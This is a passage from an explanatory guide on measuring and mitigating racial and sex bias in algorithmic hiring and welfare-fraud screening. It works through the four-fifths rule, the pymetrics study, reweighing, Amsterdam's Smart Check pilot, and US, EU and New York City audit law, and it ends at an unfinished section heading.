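They trace the confusion to a 2015 computer science paper that defined disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less. That definition treated evidence of disparate impact as conclusive and extended the rule from employment to any yes-or-no decision. It also used the majority group as the basis for comparison, instead of the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose an employer selects 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority. The 1978 rule divides 40 by 60 and flags the majority's ratio of 0.67. The 2015 formula divides 60 by 40, which gives 1.5, and flags nothing.

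Software toolkits then spread the 80% threshold. Six of the seven toolkits that Watkins and colleagues surveyed suggested it, including products for mortgage lenders. The hiring company pymetrics, in the instructions for its own toolkit, called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Fairlearn, the seventh, suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and then used the 80% from AI Fairness 360 instead.

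The four-fifths threshold is also hard to justify as an ethical standard. If an employer selects 50% of one group and 41% of another, the ratio is 0.82 and the employer passes. With 100,000 people in each group, equal rates would give the second group 9,000 more places. An employer with 50 people in each group can fail over a difference of six places.

Still, there is a good practical case for using the 80% threshold to decide which employers to investigate first. An agency with few staff can't investigate every employer, and the ratio needs only four counts. It also measures the size of the gap, which a significance test does badly. An agency that relied on z alone would pursue large employers over gaps of one percentage point and almost never look at small ones. Because the agency publishes the threshold in advance, employers can't pick a more convenient one. These reasons don't justify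 software that labels a model "fair" at 0.81, or a lender that uses the threshold without explaining why it suits loans.

### Pooling jobs or testing them separately

The same company, pymetrics, later became the subject of the largest independent study of a hiring algorithm in use. The result depended on whether the researchers combined all the jobs or tested them one at a time. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains the difference with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Here is a version of that case with invented numbers:

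| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 500 (36%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.96 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, each disadvantaging a different group, but the pooled figure passes easily. Pooling can also create a gap, as it did in the Berkeley admissions case.

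Testing each job separately shrinks the sample in each test, which makes a gap harder to detect. If the invented employer's 2,000 applicants were spread evenly over 20 branches, each with rates of 50% and 38%, z would be 1.2 in every branch and none would show a significant gap. An analyst can recover the lost information by averaging the 20 branches' gaps, which brings z back to 5.4. But averaging would miss most of the warehouse and finance gaps, because they point in opposite directions, so an auditor also needs the separate results.

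### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 on how much they played like those employees, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation.

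Bommasani and colleagues compared each group with the group that had the highest selection rate at the same position. They counted the position as having adverse impact against a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. This is stricter than the 1978 wording, under which a smaller gap can also count.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
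|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Every group passes the adverse impact test when the positions are pooled, but 82 of the 772 positions tested separately (10.62%) had adverse impact against Black applicants. The researchers left out the rest of the 1,746 positions because fewer than 30 applicants to each had reported their race. The 82 are 4.7% of all positions, but nobody knows how many of the untested ones would have failed.

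The corrected column uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which removed 54 of the 136 positions first flagged for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected count may be equally relevant to enforcement, since an agency can choose to investigate a single employer. The correction accounts for the number of positions tested, but not for comparing each group with whichever group happened to do best. That comparison probably exaggerates some gaps at positions with few applicants, by Lum and colleagues' reasoning. Even white applicants, who had the highest pooled rate, had an average ratio of 0.96 across positions. The average for Black applicants was 0.84, so averaging the ratios for each position would also have produced a pass.

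The affected positions were popular. They received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one. (The researchers' summary for Stanford HAI describes the 26% as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications.) If these models had recommended everyone at the rate of the most favoured group, 11,513 more applications from Black people would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, whose affected positions were fewer but larger, the figure is 29,320.

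Race was missing for 59.83% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected, since some affected people don't appear in the data and some positions fell below the minimum of 30. Their reasoning is convincing for those counts, but the 10.62% could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't. Employers also decided whether pymetrics could collect this information, so those that refused may be missing altogether. The applicants were spread around the world, with London the most common city, but the racial categories and the legal test were American.

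The study doesn't show that any employer broke the law or that a fairer model was available. It also doesn't compare the models with the decisions the same employers would have made without them. The summary's claim that the tools "increase racial bias" therefore goes further than the evidence.

### Two earlier checks of the same company

Researchers at pymetrics had already published selection rates for many groups and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US standards. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data. They object that the guidelines were meant to identify discrimination in a particular job, which an average over 156 employers does not measure. New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to allow such pooling.

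Outside researchers had also examined pymetrics in 2021, in a study the company funded. According to Bommasani and colleagues, they inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The later dataset contained the results of 555 models. Both studies can be right, so the funding need not explain their different conclusions. A model can satisfy a constraint on the people used to build it and still select unequally among the people who apply. The later researchers' agreement with pymetrics gave the company 30 days to review the paper and let it remove confidential information, but not findings.

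### Rejected everywhere

All the metrics so far measure one decision at a time, so they can't detect when every employer rejects the same person. Suppose 1,000 people apply to two employers, each of which selects half of them. About 250 people are rejected twice if the employers decide independently, and 500 if they use the same model. Each employer's selection rate and every group's impact ratio are the same in both cases.

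Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for being rejected from every position one applies to. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would put that figure at roughly 3% (0.418⁴). Among the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, but that is only about 21 of 522 people. Some repeated rejections occurred because different employers shared 42 of the models and pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. One poor set of results could therefore count against someone for most of a year.

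The researchers compared the pymetrics results with the field experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US firms, where rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore result from relying on one vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters had designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak candidate may be rejected everywhere, even by unrelated employers. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

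A simulation further supports their case. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable for everything. But when the simulated applicants applied only to positions connected with their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Detecting this requires linking each person's results across employers, which an employer auditing its own system cannot do. The harm can also fall equally on every group, in which case discrimination law may offer no remedy.

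### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

An employer can turn a failing result into a pass without falsifying any data. The table starts from the usual 50% and 38% and adds some invented details.

| Choice made after seeing the 0.76 | What the employer can report | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the best quarter, when the system selected 125 of 250 people from Group A and 105 of 250 from Group B | Ratio of 0.84 | The start and end dates |
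| Add a second job with 1,000 applicants per group, where it selected 42% of Group A and 48% of Group B | Ratio of 0.93 | The unit of analysis, such as one job at one employer |
| Test 20 branches separately | No significant gap in any branch | The unit, and a test that combines the branches |
| Lower the pass mark to 0.75 | A pass at 0.76 | The pass mark, with a reason for it |
| Switch to true positive rates | Ratio of 1.00 | One main metric, with a promise to publish the others |

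Because each choice can be justified, the practice is hard to spot, even for the person doing it. The latest quarter may reflect the current software, and a wider pool gives more reliable figures.

An employer can often reach a ratio of 0.8 by chance even when its true ratio is lower. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% and 38%, and 50 people from each group apply every month. The ratio will reach 0.8 in about 40% of months, so in any three months there is a nearly 80% chance of at least one passing result that the employer could publish. An employer that keeps testing until it passes will almost always pass eventually.

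The remedy is a written plan, dated before anyone calculates a result and given to someone outside the team, such as the client or a staff representative. Besides the items in the table, it should state how the analyst will treat small groups and missing data, which correction applies to repeated tests, and what the employer will do if the system fails. The analyst can still explore the data afterwards, but should label any further findings exploratory and publish the planned results beside them.

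A test plan set in advance is less useful if whoever writes it can guess the result. A supplier that has sold similar systems to ten other employers already knows which metric its product tends to pass, and can appear rigorous by committing to that one. The client or a regulator should therefore choose the metric and the pass mark.

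## Changing a model and measuring it again

An employer that has found a real and sizeable gap may want to change its system. Mitigation algorithms change the training data, the training objective, or the cut-off that turns scores into decisions. Any of these changes can reduce the measured gap without making applicants better off. Checking whether applicants have benefited requires a second measurement that covers more than the gap.

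### Reweighing the training data

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published the method known as reweighing in 2012, and AI Fairness 360 includes it. It leaves every record as it is but makes some records count for more than others during training. Each record gets this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Half of the invented employer's 2,000 applicants are in Group A and 40% of all applicants are qualified, so qualified members of Group A would make up 20% of the data if the two were unrelated. They make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 0.80.

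| | People | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 500 | 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80 | 400 |
| Group A, unqualified | 500 | 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.25 = 1.20 | 600 |
| Group B, qualified | 300 | 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.15 = 1.33 | 400 |
| Group B, unqualified | 700 | 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.35 = 0.86 | 600 |

In the weighted data, 40% of each group is qualified, so group membership on its own no longer helps a model predict who is qualified. Anyone who uses these weights has decided that the model should not learn the 20-point difference in base rates. That is reasonable if label bias produced the difference, but otherwise the model learns from data that misrepresent the applicants.

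The weights may also have less effect than the employer hopes. If the model can distinguish the groups, reweighing multiplies its estimated odds that a person is qualified by 0.67 in Group A (0.80 ÷ 1.20) and by 1.56 in Group B (1.33 ÷ 0.86). With a cut-off of 0.35 for both groups, this has the same effect as keeping the old scores and using cut-offs of about 0.45 for Group A and 0.26 for Group B. But nobody in Group A has an old score between 0.35 and 0.45, and nobody in Group B has one between 0.26 and 0.35, so the shortlist and the impact ratio of 0.76 stay the same.

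If an analyst forgets to remove the weights before measuring, the employer's existing system will appear to select 44% of each group, an impact ratio of 1.00, even though none of its decisions have changed.

### Constrained training and separate cut-offs

Ordinary training minimizes the number or size of a model's errors. Constrained training adds a condition, for example that groups' selection rates may differ by no more than five percentage points. Fairlearn's best-known method trains a series of models. After each one, it raises the penalty for whichever group's limit that model broke. It then combines the models by picking one at random for each prediction, so the same applicant could get a different answer on a second run.

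Separate cut-offs need no retraining. The employer keeps its scores and lowers the cut-off for Group B until the chosen metric is equal for both groups. The method is cheap and easy to explain, but it carries the greatest legal risk. A member of Group A who scores 0.20 and gets no interview can point to somebody in Group B with the same score who got one. The US has banned such cut-offs in employment tests since 1991. Elsewhere, laws against treating people less favourably because of their race or sex may also prohibit them.

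After reweighing or constrained training, the finished model doesn't need a person's group as an input. These methods therefore look safer than ones that use group membership to make decisions, but the difference may be mostly one of form. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, cite research by Michael Lohaus and colleagues, who found that several methods of enforcing equal selection rates made statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals. An employer shouldn't assume that a court would look only at the model's inputs.

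### Closing a gap by making people worse off

That paper is mainly about levelling down, where a gap closes because the better-off group loses something. Its example is an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can start by moving borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually the extra false alarms outweigh the benefit, and part of the gap remains. A method that must make the rates of missed cases equal will then move borderline white patients to "low risk", so that more of their cancers go unnoticed without any benefit to Black patients.

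Making two groups' rates equal usually raises one group's rate a little and lowers the other's, though developers rarely intend this. Equal rates can be high or low, so developers pick the most accurate model among those with equal rates. Changing the decisions a model is least sure of reduces accuracy least, and both groups include such decisions, so the most accurate model usually changes some in each group.

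Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example with three different metrics, after allowing the model to become more complex. Each time, the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost. Reweighing in AI Fairness 360 had the same effect, and some of that toolkit's other code samples failed to improve fairness even on their own training data. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't show whether the losses were avoidable. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most methods narrowed the gap between groups by lowering every group's average true positive rate.

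The invented employer could face the same choice with the replacement model considered earlier, which selects 76% of Group A's qualified applicants and 66% of Group B's.

| | Group A's qualified people selected | Group B's qualified people selected | Gap | Qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 380 of 500 (76%) | 198 of 300 (66%) | 10 points | 222 |
| Raise Group B | 380 of 500 (76%) | 228 of 300 (76%) | 0 | 192 |
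| Meet in the middle | 355 of 500 (71%) | 213 of 300 (71%) | 0 | 232 |
| Lower Group A | 330 of 500 (66%) | 198 of 300 (66%) | 0 | 272 |

A supplier that reports only the gap can describe all three changes as a complete success. To tell them apart, the client needs each group's rate before and after the change, and the number of qualified people rejected. The client should also ask how many people in each group went from selected to rejected, and how many unqualified people the new system selects, since raising Group B's rate usually means more wasted interviews.

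Taking something away from everyone is sometimes defensible. Facing a lawsuit to stop it from marrying same-sex couples, Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences until the state's law was settled, as a way of pressing for equal rights. Jackson, Mississippi, also treated everyone alike, but for the opposite reason. It closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them, and the Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that people who enforce fairness metrics seldom give any reason, and may not know that they have made anyone worse off. They would rather set a minimum rate that every group must reach.

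### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Outsiders can seldom follow a corrected model from its first test into real use, but Amsterdam let them do so with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The fullest technical account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published with its code and data. European privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures deserve little weight.

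Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), produced with MIT Technology Review. The city meant Smart Check to take over the first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

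The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality, age or postcode. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Investigators had found more than half of the training cases "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. In ordinary screening, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

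Lighthouse Reports calculated four metrics for the original model.

| People flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

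The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that a measure of the model's efficiency. The choice made the disparity look smaller than the false positive rate would have. On the city's metric, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, but among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch ones were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. With those base rates, equalising the false positive share at, say, 15% would still leave false positive rates of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones.

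### From a passed test to a failed pilot

For the first serious test, the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Besides the 30% disparity by Dutch nationality, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also measured its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

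The team then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. Among people who had warranted investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western ones more, and among the rest it did the reverse. The reweighing formula produces the same pattern for the employer's Groups A and B. The nationality gap in false positive share almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

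Other gaps grew. The difference in false discovery rates widened substantially, as expected given the conflict between the metrics. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned officials that equal figures by nationality could still hide discrimination against migrant women.

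In the middle of 2023 the city put nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model.

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, first test | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

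The pilot also increased the number of investigations, which the model was supposed to reduce, and applications flagged by the model warranted investigation about as often as those that caseworkers picked. That comparison is rough because, according to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could compare it only with their earlier record. According to the Pulitzer Center story, however, a human reviewed the same applications in parallel.

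Chance may explain part of the reversal. If the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, the 22% relative difference would give a z of 1.4, which is not significant. With rates of 36.6% and 30%, the relative difference would be the same, but z would be 2.8, which is significant. The strength of the evidence for "22% more likely" therefore depends on how common wrong flags were.

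In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city's head of social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

### What people learned from it

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model, though he accepted that the city could not say for certain that it wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink thought he could not justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had wanted the system to spare people needless checks, now rules out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants. He thinks the city may have made a mistake by starting with one of the most complicated systems.

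The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project long before there were any results. It persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Reweighting does not address that objection. One long-standing member, Anke van der Vliet, agreed that the caseworkers' system also discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the cost of living and the distrust claimants face.

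Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that cancelling it meant returning to a process that the city's own figures showed was biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody tried to correct systematically. In October 2023, the city's executive had told the regional audit office that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm (Municipality of Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). It also agreed that it should itself approve high-risk algorithms.

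De Zwart draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the city applied every tool recommended by advocates of responsible AI to something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He suggests building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Amnesty International goes further and wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

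Berkers and Chen are right that stopping the software did nothing for the women and Dutch nationals whom caseworkers wrongly flag, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Their argument would be a stronger reason to keep Smart Check if it had outperformed the caseworkers, but it produced more investigations and was no better at choosing them. The city therefore had grounds to stop using it even if the bias was partly due to chance. Returning to older methods is also no reason to stop measuring bias. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports on an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly.

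### Why a model can pass a test and fail in use

Smart Check failed partly because its training data differed from ordinary applicants. Suppose a model flags half of the people who warrant investigation and 30% of those who don't. If half of all applicants warrant investigation, the model flags 40% of applicants, and about 63% of the flags are correct. If only 7% warrant it, the model flags 31%, and 11% of the flags are correct. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the excess flags by raising the cut-off.

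A lower base rate doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. If 7% of each group warranted investigation, the false positive rates of 28% and 37% from the earlier calculation would mean wrongly flagging 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch ones. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Several other changes could have contributed to the deterioration. More than a year passed between the last test applications and the pilot. In that time, the mix of applicants may have changed, or the 15 facts may have become better predictors for one group than for another. Weights that offset a disparity among past investigations can overcorrect if that disparity is smaller among new applicants. Staff decide whether a flag was justified, and they may judge differently when a real person's benefits depend on the answer. Lighthouse Reports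 found it hard to determine what caused the deterioration, and one short pilot probably doesn't provide enough evidence to do so.

Adjusting any model until it passes a test also fits it more closely to that particular test, so the final check needs data that was not used in the adjustments. The computer vision study that Mittelstadt and colleagues cite found that none of the published methods it examined had used such data to determine error rates.

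### Monitoring after launch

An organisation that monitors a live system needs information about the people the system did not flag. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry for Smart Check, describes a procedure in which enforcement staff checked every flagged application. The others went to ordinary caseworkers, who could still refer them. The city would therefore have learned much more about wrong flags than about missed cases. Checking a small random sample of the unflagged applications would provide the missing information, but it would also subject some people to extra scrutiny.

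A comparison group is just as useful. If caseworkers had screened a random half of the applications, a change in who was applying would have affected both halves, and the city could have distinguished it from a fault in the model. The monitoring team also needs to keep collecting data on every group, including those that passed the first test, and to record every change to the cut-off, the application form or the welfare rules.

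Small pilots can't detect small disparities. For a difference between 10% and 12.2% to reach significance, the city would have needed about 1,570 women and 1,570 men, roughly twice the number in the whole pilot. It could have run the pilot for longer, but that would have put more people through needless investigations. Officials should therefore agree before launch on what would make them stop the pilot, such as a rise in total investigations, which shows up much sooner than a gap between groups.

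They should also correct what they have told the public. As of its last update in September 2025, the city's register entry listed Smart Check as "out of use" but still described the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and more equal in its treatment of almost all groups. The entry did not mention the pilot's findings.

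## Bias audits required by law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on hiring software to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year, and to publish them. No government had required this before, and researchers have since examined the audits' contents. An impact ratio is only part of a discrimination case, and judges must also settle several matters that no toolkit computes.

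### Disparate impact in US courts

Suppose a rejected applicant from Group B sues the invented employer for disparate impact. She can show that the system selects 38% of her group and 50% of Group A, but the judge has to decide which applicants to compare. Among applicants with a trade certificate, the system selects 70% of each group. If the judge accepts that only certificate holders were realistic candidates, the gap disappears.

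If the gap stands, the employer can defend the system as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Equal true positive rates don't prove this, because the employer has to show that the system selects for something that matters in the job. An employer that can show this may keep a system with an impact ratio of 0.76.

The applicant can still win if the employer refused an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity. Suppose a work-sample test would select equally good staff and have an impact ratio of 0.90. A toolkit can compare the test with the employer's method, but only after someone has thought of the test and tried it.

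The ratio doesn't determine the remedy either. At Group A's selection rate, the employer would have shortlisted 120 more people from Group B, but nobody can tell which of the 620 rejected applicants they would have been. Under Title VII, a judge in a disparate-impact case can order the employer to change its practice or pay lost wages, but compensatory and punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination.

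### Indirect discrimination in the EU

The nearest European equivalent is indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed how the EU's Court of Justice and national courts decide such cases. The claimant must show that a harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on people in a similar situation. The employer must then justify the practice or rebut the claim.

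EU law has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. Judges usually rely on phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more". In the few cases where they gave percentages, they measured the share of women among the people harmed. The Court of Justice treated 80% as enough in one case and about 87% in two others. One of its Advocates General, who advise the judges, thought 60% was probably too low. A smaller disparity can be enough if it has persisted for years.

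In the invented example, Group B makes up 620 of the 1,120 rejected applicants, or 55%. Measured this way, the gap looks modest, although it fails the four-fifths rule. The percentage also depends on how many people from each group apply. If 4,000 people from Group B and 1,000 from Group A applied and the system selected half of each group, Group B would make up 80% of those rejected even though the selection rates were equal.

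The choice of comparison group can decide a European case too. Danish law required extra identification from some foreign-born people who wanted a car loan, and a borrower complained of ethnic discrimination. The Court of Justice disagreed, because a person's country of birth doesn't establish their ethnic group. A Swedish court was more flexible and accepted that a job's language requirement could disadvantage anyone who wasn't Swedish, though it found the requirement justified. An analyst with only a "country of birth" column could therefore measure a large gap that counts as evidence of ethnic discrimination in one court but not in another.

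The area the statistics cover also matters. The Court of Justice rejected figures about part-time workers in Berlin because the rule at issue applied throughout Germany. Some claimants need no statistics. When a German state favoured job applicants who had done military service, the court found the disadvantage to women obvious, since only men had to serve.

Whether a gap can support a legal claim also depends on the sector. The EU directives that Wachter and colleagues discuss prohibit discrimination based on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation at work, but not in access to goods and services. An age gap in hiring could therefore support a claim under the directives, but an age gap in lending could support a claim only if national law went further.

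Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as deliberate and mostly good. They worry that building a fixed metric and threshold into software would shift decisions from judges to developers, who could pick whichever metric suited them. But flexibility also leaves honest developers with little guidance. Rejected applicants are worse off still, because they seldom see how a system treated anyone else and may never suspect discrimination. The court has ruled that employers need not hand over other people's personal data to help applicants prove discrimination.

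They propose a standard set of statistics that compares groups within relevant categories, much as the comparison of certificate holders above does. Judges would start from the same statistics in every case but still interpret the results themselves. That would help claimants, but somebody must decide which categories are relevant. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that both computer scientists and judges often leave such normative assumptions unstated.

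### The law in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and the moves against the Uniform Guidelines in 2026 went further. Title VII's disparate-impact provisions remain, so applicants can still sue, but they can expect less help from federal investigators in finding evidence.

Some states have taken the opposite approach. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that it requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and bars them from using it in a discriminatory way. Under California rules in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim, which gives employers a legal reason to measure bias and a reason to act on the results.

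The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. Providers will have to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards meant to set out the details were late. The Act does not specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap between groups. Providers of hiring systems will generally assess their own compliance, and do not have to publish selection rates by group.

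New York City's law therefore remains the main test of what happens when a government makes employers publish such figures.

### Which employers New York's law covers

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's consumer and worker protection department wrote the rules. After two delays, the law took effect on 5 July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools" that produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about candidates for jobs or promotion.

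The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose a recruiter bases a shortlist 40% on a software score, 30% on the résumé and 30% on a phone call. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If each counts for a third, the law doesn't apply, even though the same software may reject the same people.

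The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the rule sets no professional qualifications for auditors. A member of the public raised this in the comments on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, arguing that auditors are an industry with their own commercial interests and might favour large clients.

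Another commenter thought the city was focusing on the wrong problem. He wrote that recruiters who glance at a CV for ten seconds are biased too, and that nobody can audit their reasons. His complaint has some merit, because the law requires no figures about human screening.

### Selection rates and median scores

If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The audit need not cover age or disability. The formula matches the one in the federal guidelines, but the city wrote it into its own rule, so it would still apply if those guidelines were withdrawn. The categories are more vulnerable to federal changes because the city takes them from a federal reporting form.

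If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates a "scoring rate", the share of each category that scores above the median of everyone assessed. The median of the invented employer's 2,000 scores is 0.20, and 500 people in Group A and 380 in Group B score above it, so the audit would report a ratio of 0.76 whatever cut-off the employer used.

| Cut-off in use | Group A selected | Group B selected | Actual impact ratio | Ratio in the audit |
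|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 0.35 | 500 | 380 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 220 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

A vendor's clients may each use a different cut-off, so the median at least gives them a common measure, but it provides little information about what happens to applicants at any one client.

### Pooled data, test data and small groups

Audits must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. An auditor may combine records from several employers, and an employer may rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose the invented employer adds its 2,000 applicants to a pool of 98,000 from other firms, half from each group, where the tool selects 50% of Group A and 47.5% of Group B. The combined ratio is 0.95, and the employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.76.

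An auditor may use "test data", which can be invented, if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule doesn't define. The published summary must explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and how they obtained the test data.

Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example audit, Native American women are the only one of the 14 combinations of sex and race with a ratio below 0.8. They are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio. There is a reasonable statistical case for doing so, since selecting one more of them would raise the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The auditor must still give a reason for the omission, the number of applicants and their selection rate, from which readers can work out the ratio.

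(The example also contains a mistake. In the table by race, 204 of 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants are selected, but the figures for Hispanic men and women add up to 172 of 395. The 13 people left over can't account for 32 selections. The second set of figures gives a ratio of 0.84 instead of the 0.97 in the table.)

### Publication without a pass mark

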